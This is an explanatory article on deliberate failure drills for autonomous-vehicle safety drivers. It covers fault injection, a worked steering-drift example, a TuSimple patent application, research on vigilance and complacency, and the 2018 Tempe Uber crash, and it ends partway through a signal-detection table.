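# Deliberate failure drills for safety drivers in on-road autonomous-vehicle testing

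## The safety driver's job and what a failure drill is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while engaged, from sensing the surroundings to steering and braking. Companies first develop these systems in simulation and on test tracks. They later also test prototype vehicles on public roads, because real traffic produces situations that nobody thought to stage. A prototype will sometimes fail there, so a trained safety driver usually sits behind the wheel. The safety driver watches the ADS drive and takes manual control when it goes wrong, which is called a takeover.

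As an ADS improves, real failures become rarer, and a safety driver who seldom needs to act may stop watching closely or become less skilled at responding. One proposed remedy is for the company to cause failures on purpose, in low-risk conditions, so that the driver keeps expecting them and stays in practice. On a public road, this means deliberately making a vehicle malfunction near people who never agreed to take part.

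### Two duties

The industry uses levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE International. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within set conditions, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. A Level 4 prototype still carries a driver because its developer has not yet shown that the prototype can operate without one.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) gives the most direct account of the safety driver's job. The Consortium is an industry programme under SAE, and companies follow its best practice voluntarily. The document assigns the safety driver a single responsibility, operating the test vehicle safely, and divides it into two duties, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one.

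Anticipation starts before the trip. The driver needs to know what each type of sensor does badly, what has changed in the latest software, and which roads, weather and hours the system was designed for (its operational design domain). On the road, the driver watches for the kinds of situations that the automated driving system has handled badly before. Control is a separate skill. The driver has to go from not driving to braking or steering correctly within a second or two. Someone who is excellent at evasive manoeuvres can still fail at the job by looking away. The driver of an Uber test car was looking away before it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

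BSI's *Safety driver* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, adds that the driver enforces the operational design domain and acts in accordance with the safety case, the documented argument that a trial is acceptably safe. That argument depends partly on the driver, so a company that experiments on the driver is also experimenting on its own safety case.

The safety driver is often not alone in the vehicle. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people on board for early-stage testing, so that one can concentrate on safety while the other monitors the system and takes notes. In test trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, someone from the software side usually occupies the second seat. Members of the public may also be aboard. MOIA's *What is their job?*, a help page for riders in the German company's automated vehicles, asks passengers to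 talk to the safety driver as little as possible.

In a real failure on 6 April 2022, a truck running technology from the developer TuSimple veered left across Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barricade, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report listed in the AI Incident Database. The Drive describes footage in which the steering wheel jerks left and the driver frantically turns it back. It also relays the *Journal*'s account of an internal memo, according to which the system, after a reboot, had executed a left-turn command two and a half minutes old. TuSimple's own filing to the US road-safety regulator, also reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes the driver and a test engineer trying to engage an ADS that was not functional. The company maintained that nobody was hurt. Nothing in the traffic could have warned the driver of the turn, so safety depended almost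 entirely on the second duty.

### Four choices that define a drill

A failure drill is a real or apparent failure that someone causes on purpose to exercise or test a safety driver. One way to run a drill is fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault into a system. Drills vary widely depending on four choices, and most arguments about them go wrong when two people have different versions in mind.

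A trainer can inject faults at several points in an ADS. Sensors feed a perception stage that identifies objects, a prediction stage estimates where those objects will go, a planning stage picks a path, and a control stage turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Systems and methods for injecting faults into an autonomy system*, a patent from Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet, describes a tool that can corrupt the data passing between any two of these stages. It can discard part of the laser scan, as if mud covered the sensor. It can delete every cyclist from the list of perceived objects, or relabel a pedestrian as a cyclist. It can also alter a prediction so that a cyclist staying in the bike lane appears about to cross, remove a planned stop at a crosswalk, or send the steering a command that the control stage never issued. A drill can also fault only the display, for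 instance by showing a takeover alert when no takeover is needed.

Where the trainer injects a fault affects how well they can predict its effect. A corrupted laser scan may have no visible effect, because another sensor covers the gap, or it may lead to hard braking several seconds later. A corrupted steering command moves the car almost at once and in a known direction. Trainers who want a particular motion therefore have good reason to inject the fault late in the chain from sensors to controls.

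Failure drills can be physical or apparent. A physical drill changes how the vehicle moves. An apparent drill gives the driver a false alert or display without changing the vehicle's path.

Drills differ in how much the driver knows beforehand. The trainer can announce the exact moment, disclose only that drills happen on some shifts, or disclose nothing. The second option covers a wide range, since a driver who expects a fault in the next ten minutes is in a very different state from one who expects a fault some time this month.

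Failure drills could be run in a simulator, on a closed course or on public roads. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, but the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium cautions that simulators cannot fully reproduce the feel of a moving vehicle. A closed course, meaning a test track or other site that excludes the public, provides that feel without bystanders. The Consortium places fault-injection training on closed courses, after exercises in which the trainee learns how the ADS normally behaves. The training includes scenarios beyond the system's abilities and others in which the ADS runs in a degraded state. Refresher training repeats fault injection because, the Consortium reasons, public-road testing seldom calls on those skills. The Consortium says fault-injection evaluations should never take place on public roads.

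The term "failure drill" covers both a routine exercise on a track, which industry guidance recommends, and an unannounced steering fault in traffic, which that guidance rules out.

### One physical drill, step by step

Suppose a test car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, about 45 mph) in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane. The car is 1.9 metres wide, which leaves 0.85 metres on either side. The trainer has planned a slow drift to the right, toward an empty shoulder. The figures in this example are illustrative.

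The drill begins with a **trigger check**. In Woven Planet's design, software checks the current situation against preset rules and injects the fault only if they are met. The rules can refer to location, time, weather and light, the presence of pedestrians or other vehicles, the car's own speed and steering, the time since the last injected fault, and the driver's experience. Rules can also suppress a fault. For this drill, the rules might require a straight dry road in daylight, nobody on the shoulder, no vehicle alongside, and a driver with a minimum number of logged hours. Woven Planet also describes choosing faults based on a driver's record, so someone who reacted too slowly to one kind may get that kind again. This is a sensible way to teach, but it gives each fault to the driver least able to handle it.

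Next comes the **injection**. The tool replaces the steering command on its way to the actuator. Simply adding a small offset might not be enough, since ordinary feedback in the control stage would steer against the drift and cancel it. The substitute command holds the wheel slightly to the right and gives the car a constant sideways acceleration, *a*, of 0.3 metres per second squared. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, this takes a little under two degrees at the steering wheel. After *t* seconds the car has moved sideways by ½*at*²:

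| Time since injection | Sideways distance | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.04 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 0.15 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 0.34 m | 0.45 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 0.60 m | 0.60 m/s |
| 2.4 s | 0.86 m | 0.72 m/s |
| 3.0 s | 1.35 m | 0.90 m/s |

The driver cannot detect the fault the moment it begins. In the first half-second the car moves four centimetres sideways, which hardly anyone would see, although the driver might feel the wheel turn. If the driver begins to steer back at two seconds, the car has by then travelled 40 metres along the road and drifted 0.60 metres sideways.

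The car keeps drifting briefly after the takeover. It is moving sideways at 0.6 metres per second, and a driver who counters with a sideways acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.12 metres to stop that motion. The total drift is 0.72 metres, which leaves 0.13 metres to the lane line. A driver who begins later than about 2.2 seconds crosses the line.

These margins shrink at higher speeds and in wider vehicles. At the same steering angle, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so an uncorrected car at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) reaches the line in 1.6 seconds instead of 2.4. A truck 2.6 metres wide has only half a metre on each side, so at the drift rate in the table it would reach the line in 1.8 seconds.

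**Cancellation** must happen the moment the driver takes over, or the driver will have to steer against the injected command. It must also happen if the driver does nothing, which requires a backstop, an independent mechanism that ends the drill safely. A simple timer is not enough, because if the fault expires at 1.5 seconds, the car is still moving sideways at 0.45 metres per second and something must steer it back. Cancellation must also leave nothing behind in the software. The stale left turn in Tucson did not happen in a drill, but it shows what an old steering command can do when a system fails to erase it.

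The next step is **logging**. Woven Planet distinguishes three intervals. Detection time runs from the fault to the start of the corrective action, resolution time from that start to its completion, and reaction time from the fault to completion. In the example they are 2.0, 0.4 and 2.4 seconds, if arresting the drift counts as completion. But in Woven Planet's own example for a safety driver, reaction time ends when the driver disengages the ADS. In many cars this happens at the first firm turn of the wheel, which would make the reaction time 2.0 seconds. Two companies could therefore report different "reaction times" for identical behaviour. The severity of the fault also affects the measured times, because a gentle drift takes longer to become noticeable than a sharp one and so makes the same driver look slower.

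The last step is the **debrief**. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium already asks crews to brief engineers after each trip and to document every unplanned intervention. The company plans a surprise drill but the driver doesn't expect it, so it needs its own label in the records. Without one, engineers may spend days looking for a defect that a colleague introduced on purpose, and the company's count of real failures will be wrong.

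### Testing software and training people

Engineers were injecting faults into automated vehicles well before anyone proposed doing it for the driver's benefit. *AVFI*, a fault injector from 2018, introduces faults to measure how well the driving software withstands conditions that would otherwise be rare. Woven Planet's tool records how an automatic safeguard or a human responds to a fault, and the company lists safety-driver training among the uses of the data.

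Software tests and driver drills use the same tool, but their risks differ greatly. In a software test, the safety driver protects against a bad result. The crew can know which fault is coming and on which stretch of road, and the driver can sit with hands on the wheel, without spoiling the measurement, because the software's response does not depend on what the driver knows. A drill tests the driver. Advance warning would spoil the measurement, at least if the aim is to learn how the driver copes with surprise, and safety depends on a person whose ability to intervene is in doubt.

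Software tests and physical drills also have opposite criteria for success. A software test succeeds when a redundant sensor or a monitoring routine handles the fault and the driver never has to act. In a physical drill, the fault has to reach the driver, so the trainer must switch off, delay or bypass some of the safeguards that a software test checks. Woven Planet mentions one such safeguard in passing, the deviation boundaries, which limit how far the car may stray from its planned path before the ADS disengages. Its tool can widen them. Tight boundaries would stop the drift in the example before most drivers had noticed it, while wide ones give the driver time to respond but also let the car leave its lane.

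A failure drill is also harder to repeat than a software fault-injection test. Engineers can inject the same fault into the same software a thousand times, but a driver who has met a fault once is no longer naive to it.

Woven Planet argues for moving tests off the track because isolated sites are often unavailable, staged conditions are often rudimentary, and neither staging nor simulation fully shows how a response mechanism will work in uncontrolled surroundings. This is a reasonable argument for testing software. It also has some force for testing drivers, since people behave differently on a track, but a drill off the track relies on the protection that it has just weakened.

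### The European patent application

The clearest written proposal for using fault injection on safety drivers is *Apparatus and Method for Safety Driver Training*, a European patent application (EP4494964A1) by Panttila, Zhang and colleagues. Its abstract describes a system that receives a selection of faults, injects them into a vehicle operating in autonomous mode, detects the safety driver's response, and works out the driver's reaction time.

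The library record of the European application names the inventors but no applicant. Two other records suggest that the application probably came from TuSimple, the company whose truck crashed in Tucson. Prosecution Insights' *Fault Injection Tool for Safety Driver Training*, a web record of a US application with closely matching wording, names TuSimple as assignee and dates the original filing to July 2023, fifteen months after the crash. Yu-Ju Hsu, an inventor on the European application, is also named on a TuSimple patent about steering and braking after a failure, *Techniques to control a driving behavior of a vehicle* (Wahba, Hsu and colleagues, 2023).

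The US claims, the numbered statements that define what the applicant wants to own, describe the method in more detail. Each fault lasts for a preset time and may affect steering, acceleration, braking, the stopping procedure or the trailer. The system tags every injected fault with a time stamp and the driver's response, then compiles a session report that can include video and audio of the driver.

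None of the twenty claims limits where the drill takes place. They require an autonomous vehicle in autonomous mode, which could be a truck on a closed course or on Interstate 10. They set no condition about nearby traffic, and their only backstop is the fault's preset duration. This breadth means little, because applicants draft claims broadly to stop competitors from copying an idea, and a patent doesn't give its owner permission to do anything on a road. The filing also doesn't show that TuSimple ever ran such a drill in traffic.

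The suffix A1 means that the application has been published, which European offices do routinely whether or not they later grant a patent. In the United States, an examiner rejected all twenty claims on 3 April 2026, according to Prosecution Insights. The examiner found that choosing faults and timing a person's response is an abstract idea carried out on ordinary computer parts, and that the earlier application behind Woven Planet's patent had already disclosed the whole method. The rejection is non-final, so TuSimple can still amend its claims or argue against it.

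### Hard cases

A **scheduled manual takeover** is not a failure drill, because nothing has failed or seemed to fail. Drivers often switch off the ADS for ordinary reasons, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium lists the end of a prescribed test, the edge of the operational design domain and a rest break among them. The driver practises the hand movements of a takeover and gets some time at the wheel, but has no failure to detect. The same is true if an instructor in the passenger seat calls out "take over" at random moments. If the vehicle's display shows the same instruction as though the ADS had issued it, the exercise becomes an apparent drill.

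A **false alert** therefore counts, provided that someone triggers it to exercise the driver. The car holds its course until the driver reacts, but the driver may then brake or swerve, so an apparent drill can still end in a physical manoeuvre. People also seem to treat a false alert differently from a fault that arrives with no alert. DEKRA, the German vehicle-inspection company, describes an experiment in its 2024 road safety report in which people riding in automated mode spent 35 percent of their time watching the traffic and the vehicle's controls when nothing had gone wrong, about 44 percent after a false alarm, and 54 percent after a silent error. These people had another task to do, whereas a safety driver's job is to watch all the time, so the figures support little more than keeping the two kinds of drill separate.

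**Fault injection meant to test the software** is not a failure drill, even if the driver ends up taking over, because nobody caused the fault for the driver's sake. But if engineers inject a braking fault to check a safeguard, and a trainer arranges for the driver not to know, the session is both a software test and a drill, and it carries the drill's risk.

A **company-wide mock emergency** is a drill in the everyday sense, but not a failure drill. After a power cut on 20 December 2025 left hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on vehicle safety, called for a full-scale emergency rehearsal in the city. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that he compared it to the full-scale exercise that the US aviation regulator requires airports to stage every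 three years. Such a rehearsal exposes wrong phone numbers and missing plans among remote staff, fire crews and hospitals. The taxis have no safety driver who could practise taking over from the driving seat. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), which absorbed much of the Consortium's text, also leaves out remote test drivers, because too little was known about testing with them to offer even preliminary guidance.

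The hardest case is a **knowingly weaker software release**. Suppose a company has two versions of its ADS, and the older one fails five times as often. If the company puts the older one on the road because the newer one is not ready, the extra failures are a foreseen consequence, not a drill. If it chooses the older one to give its drivers more to do, every extra failure meets the definition of a drill because the company caused it on purpose to exercise the driver. This drill lacks most of the steps in the worked example. No trigger check keeps the failure away from a school crossing, and nobody can cancel it on cue because the fault is in the software itself. SAE asks that qualified staff confirm that any live tuning of the software during a test poses no unacceptable risk before anyone allows it. A company that picked the worse version to exercise its drivers would have to pass a similar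 check, even though it intended the added failures.

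## Why rarer failures make safety drivers less reliable

The case for failure drills begins with the claim that improving an automated driving system (ADS) can make a test vehicle more dangerous for a while. If the safety driver's reliability falls faster than the ADS's failure rate, more failures end badly.

Drivers might become less reliable as failures become rarer without the total number of badly handled failures going up. Drills could be worth having even then, but they would be urgent if drivers became so much less reliable that the total rose.

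### Koopman and Osyk's model

The strong claim has its clearest statement in a paper co-written by Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who called for the San Francisco emergency rehearsal. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the safety driver and the ADS as one combined system. Call a failure "missed" if it needed a takeover and did not get an adequate one in time. The rate of missed failures is then a product:

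missed failures per hour = ADS failures per hour × probability that the driver mishandles a failure

A driver can mishandle a failure by reacting too late, or by reacting in time but doing the wrong thing. If a driver reacts too late to 5 percent of failures and responds wrongly to 2 percent of the rest, the overall probability of mishandling a failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9 percent. Drills are meant to reduce late reactions by keeping drivers attentive, or wrong responses by keeping them in practice.

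Koopman and Osyk argue that the two factors in the formula are linked, because human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, and supervision gets harder as the ADS matures. If the driver's reliability never changed, an ADS that failed a tenth as often would produce a tenth as many missed failures.

Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong:

| ADS failures | Share the driver misses | Missed failures per hour |
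|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 per 100 hours | 20% | 0.002 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 100% | 0.001 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 100% | 0.0001 |

From the first row to the second, the ADS fails a hundredth as often, but the number of missed failures doubles because the driver misses 200 times as large a share of them. To keep that number from rising, the driver could miss no more than 10 percent of failures when they occur once per 100 hours. In a fleet of 40 cars each driving ten hours a day, drivers would miss a failure every 2.5 days at the first row's rates and every 1.25 days at the second's. Many of those failures would end harmlessly, since a car can drift out of its lane when nobody is alongside.

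The last two rows show that the problem is temporary, because a driver cannot miss more failures than occur. In this example, once the ADS fails less than once in 1,000 hours, even a sleeping driver misses fewer failures than the alert driver in the first row. The risk is highest at intermediate failure rates, and a company that keeps improving its software will eventually get past them.

The same ceiling limits when the strong claim can hold. A hundredfold improvement in the ADS can backfire only if the driver was missing fewer than 1 percent of failures before it. A driver who already missed 5 percent can get at most twenty times worse, which isn't enough to cancel the improvement.

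The model has five regions, ranging from an ADS that fails constantly to one that almost never fails. In the first, the car tries to leave the road every few seconds and should not be tested on public roads. In the second, failures are moderately frequent, so the driver expects one within seconds or minutes and stays alert. The main dangers are a clumsy response and eventual fatigue. In the third, the "valley of degraded supervision", failures are infrequent enough that the driver may have stopped paying attention when one occurs, but still frequent enough to hurt people. In the fourth, failures are very infrequent, and the ADS detects most of them and can warn the driver. Even a fairly disengaged driver copes if the warning comes early enough. In the fifth, the ADS is believed to essentially never fail, and the driver is there in case that belief is wrong.

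The curves for these regions are hypothetical. One version assumes that drivers remain fairly reliable, and another assumes that they don't. In the pessimistic version, the test vehicle passes through a valley where it is less safe than an ordinary human-driven car. The curves show that such a valley is possible, but not whether a particular company's fleet is in one.

A company would also struggle to measure how often its drivers miss failures from its own records. At one failure per 100 hours, it needs 5,000 hours of driving to collect 50 failures. If its drivers missed ten of those, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent, and by then the engineers would have replaced the software several times. Because real failures are so rare, drills could supply the measurements instead.

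Koopman and Osyk ask that any safety case for road testing show that the driver is alert enough to respond in time, that the driver will manage the failure adequately, and that a human can effectively supervise the pattern of failures. The third requirement means that a low failure rate is not automatically good. A company whose failures are too rare for drivers to supervise reliably can either strengthen its supervision or use drills to change the pattern of failures that drivers face. Drills add failures that the driver can also miss, so whether they help on balance has to be calculated separately.

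Whatever the exact curves, the model also has a practical lesson. If drivers become less reliable as the software improves, that is a particularly bad time to relax supervision, though companies may naturally want to put fewer people in the car and have them work longer stints at the wheel.

### What laboratory experiments found

The oldest relevant finding concerns time on watch rather than rarity. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. He had people watch a blank dial for two hours while a pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. The watchers missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection over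 time the **vigilance decrement**.

Mackworth's watchers were trying to do well and had nothing else to do, so laziness doesn't explain the result. But they were watching for 24 signals an hour, and a maturing ADS fails much less often than that. The experiment is good evidence that a safety driver's stint should be short, but we can't learn from it what happens when signals become a hundred times rarer.

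In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity directly by having volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. This **low-prevalence effect** supports the weak claim well. People who seldom find anything get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do so too soon.

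Wolfe's experiment does not support the strong claim. Out of 1,000 images, the volunteers would have faced 500 tools and missed 35 in the easiest condition, and faced ten and missed three in the hardest. The miss rate rose about fourfold while the targets became fifty times rarer, so total misses fell by more than 90 percent. For safety drivers to do worse than this, they would have to start out far more reliable than Wolfe's volunteers and then decline much more steeply. That could be true, but it needs evidence. A car swerving toward a kerb is much easier to notice than a faint tool in a cluttered picture, so an alert driver may well miss almost no failures.

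Researchers have also disagreed about what causes the low-prevalence effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that people had answered before they registered the target. Wolfe's group replied with harder searches in which the misses persisted. The dispute matters less for driving than for baggage screening, because a driver who realises a second too late that the car was turning into a barrier cannot correct the mistake.

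In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to the safety driver's situation by having people supervise a machine rather than search a picture. Participants monitored an automated system in a simplified flight simulation for half an hour, and the automation failed only once. Fewer people caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. People who also had other tasks did worse than people who only had to watch. The single failure makes the study valuable, since a real safety driver may go weeks between serious failures. It also limits the study, because each person supplies only one hit or miss and nobody can tell how that person would have done with practice.

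In 2018 Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton studied the same question in a driving simulator. During a 40-minute automated drive, participants watched for other vehicles that had stopped in dangerous positions at junctions. They detected fewer of these as the drive went on, and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also rated the job as demanding and stressful, so watching an ADS is evidently tiring, even if it looks restful.

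These were ordinary drivers in a simulator where nobody could get hurt, and the hazards had to come fairly often for the experimenters to measure a trend within 40 minutes. The laboratory work as a whole covers signals that arrive every few minutes, or one failure in a half-hour session, but the argument about drills concerns failures that happen every few days or weeks.

A further explanation is that people learn to trust a machine and then, often sensibly, turn their attention to something else. This is **automation complacency**, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research on it after the Uber crash in Tempe. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation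 crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites a 1982 survey of the vigilance literature for the finding that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often. The effect is weaker when the task is simple, according to the same review.

Complacent drivers stop looking, whereas Mackworth's watchers, who showed the vigilance decrement, kept looking but missed signals. Rest breaks should therefore help a tired watcher more than a complacent one, who may need some reason to believe that the machine will fail that day.

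Reliability is a matter of degree, and a driver who misses one failure in five still catches 80% of them. Some summaries of this research therefore go too far. For example, MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, says without qualification that human drivers cannot reliably take over when an automated vehicle fails.

### What working safety drivers report

Professional safety drivers might hold up better than laboratory volunteers because they are trained, can lose their jobs, and are sitting in the car that might crash. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China between March and July 2022. The drivers had worked for eight companies between them and averaged 6.8 years of professional driving.

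Their answers go against the laboratory findings. Twenty-four of the 26 said that supervising an automated vehicle took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few said their attention faded, even over long periods, and some said it sharpened the longer they drove. One driver said that more time at the wheel made him more tense.

Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons. These drivers worked on busy city streets, where something was always happening. They usually drove for no more than an hour before a break. They also feared accidents, which at some companies led to punishment or dismissal. The interviewers acknowledge, too, that drivers might not have wanted to admit to neglecting their work.

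A deeper problem with asking people about their own attention is that those who miss things may not realize it. Greenlee's participants found the job demanding too, yet their detection declined, so someone can concentrate hard and still miss more.

The interviews may not contradict Koopman and Osyk. The drivers describe cars that surprised them often, and such frequent trouble would have kept them alert. The same drivers might not stay as tense after six months with few surprises.

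Rarer failures also give safety drivers fewer chances to learn an ADS's weaknesses, a problem that comes up in the interviews but not in the vigilance experiments. Drivers learn these weaknesses mainly by watching the system perform badly, and one said it had taken him about a year to really get to know the car. When engineers release a new version, often with only a rough description of the changes, some of that knowledge goes out of date. If the new version fails once a month, the engineers may replace it before the driver has seen its weak points, so even an alert driver may not know where to look.

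Some late takeovers are deliberate rather than the result of inattention. Some companies told their drivers to be less quick to intervene, because an early takeover spoils the data on what the ADS would have done. One driver admitted that on an empty road he sometimes let odd behaviour continue out of curiosity. A company that responds to slow takeovers in its logs with drills might be trying to correct delays that its own instructions caused.

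### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90 with one safety driver on board, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route.

The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

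At that point, the ADS held off braking for one second, as it was designed to do in an emergency. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the investigation's evidence file, explains that Uber had worried about false alarms causing violent braking. The delay gave the ADS time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over. If the ADS could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before the impact. During the delay, Uber was relying on a driver who had received no warning, in the situation where the ADS was most likely to be wrong.

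A camera facing the driver showed that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her records showed that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

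An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

The driver had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The loop made up only 18 percent of her driving hours, and she had a total of 152 hours in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, also from the evidence file. The 73 trips emphasized in many accounts of the crash can therefore make her work sound more repetitive than it was. Still, she had passed that spot dozens of times with nothing going badly wrong. Her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier.

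About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging. The driver took manual control within three seconds, logged the event and switched the ADS back on ten seconds later. She could take over when alerted, but doing so did not keep her watching the road for the rest of the trip. This was a single event with a clear warning, and an unannounced failure might have shaken her more. Still, it is some evidence against expecting an occasional alert to restore a driver's attention.

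Her training does not seem to have been the problem. Uber's programme lasted at least three weeks, with classroom teaching, closed-course exercises and supervised driving on public roads. Uber taught its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. On the closed course, trainees faced motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers, so she had trained for something very close to what happened on Mill Avenue. She passed the required written and driving tests.

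Uber did much less to make sure that drivers behaved on the road as they had in training. A camera recorded every driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so little checking, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Nine lost their jobs and the other nine got more training. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this driver's recordings, and she had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

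Uber had also relaxed supervision as its confidence grew. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the ADS did. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, arguing that a new tablet had made the recording simple. The change let Uber run more cars, but it also removed the person most likely to object if the driver watched a television programme. Uber's rules allowed drivers to go up to four and a half hours without a break, although detection had declined within the first hour in both Mackworth's and Greenlee's experiments.

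The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision.

The Tempe crash is weaker evidence that rarity makes drivers unreliable than it seems, though it is often the first example people give. It involved one driver on one night, with no comparison case. She might have watched a television programme at work even if the car had failed twice as often. The crash does show how little there was to prevent a death when the driver was inattentive.

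### Complacency as a name for bad job design

In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique on his own website, Marc Green objects to the whole idea of complacency. He accepts nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. The investigators said that humans are very poor at watching reliable machines and that Uber had given the safety driver a reliable machine to watch, yet they named her as the probable cause. In Green's view, calling this "complacency" treats a predictable result of the task as a personal flaw that a better worker would not have had. He argues that no one could have watched that road with full attention for 73 laps.

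He thinks the causes were ranked this way because accident investigators habitually pick whatever happened last as the main cause. The driver was the last person who could have prevented the crash, so they called her failure the cause and everything Uber did beforehand a contribution, even though Uber had months to think about the risk and she had a few seconds.

Green is right about the word "complacency". It explains very little about why a driver missed a failure, and it tempts managers to hire more conscientious people instead of changing the job. The 18 drivers Uber caught with so little effort suggest that phone use was not one person's problem. But Green overstates how far the investigators used the term against the Uber driver. The line he quotes, "Automation complacency!", comes from a separate statement by the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, who used the same phrase about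 Uber's managers for taking the second person out of the car. The experiments also give reason to expect a driver's mind to wander on the 73rd lap, but they don't make it inevitable that a driver will stream a programme for a whole trip.

If the job is badly designed, surprising the driver with fake emergencies leaves the bad design in place, and other problems should be fixed first. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the car had no way to choose between their braking commands. In Volvo's later simulations, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made several changes that didn't require making a car malfunction in traffic. It found a way to leave the Volvo system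 on, put a second person back in the car, limited drivers to two hours without a break, and fitted a camera system that alerts both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Gaze cameras would probably have been enough in Tempe, where the driver's eyes were off the road. They are less useful when a driver is looking straight ahead but has stopped taking anything in. Mackworth's watchers missed signals while looking at the display, and a gaze camera would not have detected those lapses.

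## Whether induced failures keep drivers attentive

Supporters of failure drills hope the drills will keep drivers' minds on the road, which gaze cameras can't do. A driver who experiences more failures, even staged ones, should come to expect them and so catch more of the real ones.

The idea is much older than self-driving cars. In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors. Psychologists have since tried this many times in the laboratory, and airports have built it into their X-ray machines. Adding artificial signals usually leads people to report more of the real ones, but it is harder to establish whether they get better at telling whether a signal is present.

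### Noticing failures and responding to them

If a safety driver catches 70 percent of failures before a programme of drills and 90 percent afterwards, the catch rate alone doesn't show why. The driver may have become better at telling a failure from normal driving, or may just be jumpier and take the wheel whenever the car does anything odd.

**Signal detection theory** separates these explanations by also counting the times when someone responds when nothing is wrong. In this theory, each moment gives the driver some evidence that something is wrong. Failures usually give more evidence than harmless moments, but the amounts overlap because a harmless wobble can look worse than the first half-second of a real drift. The driver therefore takes over when the evidence passes a cut-off, called the criterion. A driver with a low criterion catches more failures but also reacts to more wobbles.

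The hit rate is the share of failures that the driver responds to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless moments that get the same response. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A d′ of zero means the driver responds equally often to failures and to harmless moments. A larger d′ means the driver is better at telling them apart.

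Say that before the drills the driver also took over in 5 percent of harmless moments. Since z(70%) is 0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645, d′ is about 2.17. What the drills achieved depends on what then happened to the false alarms:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
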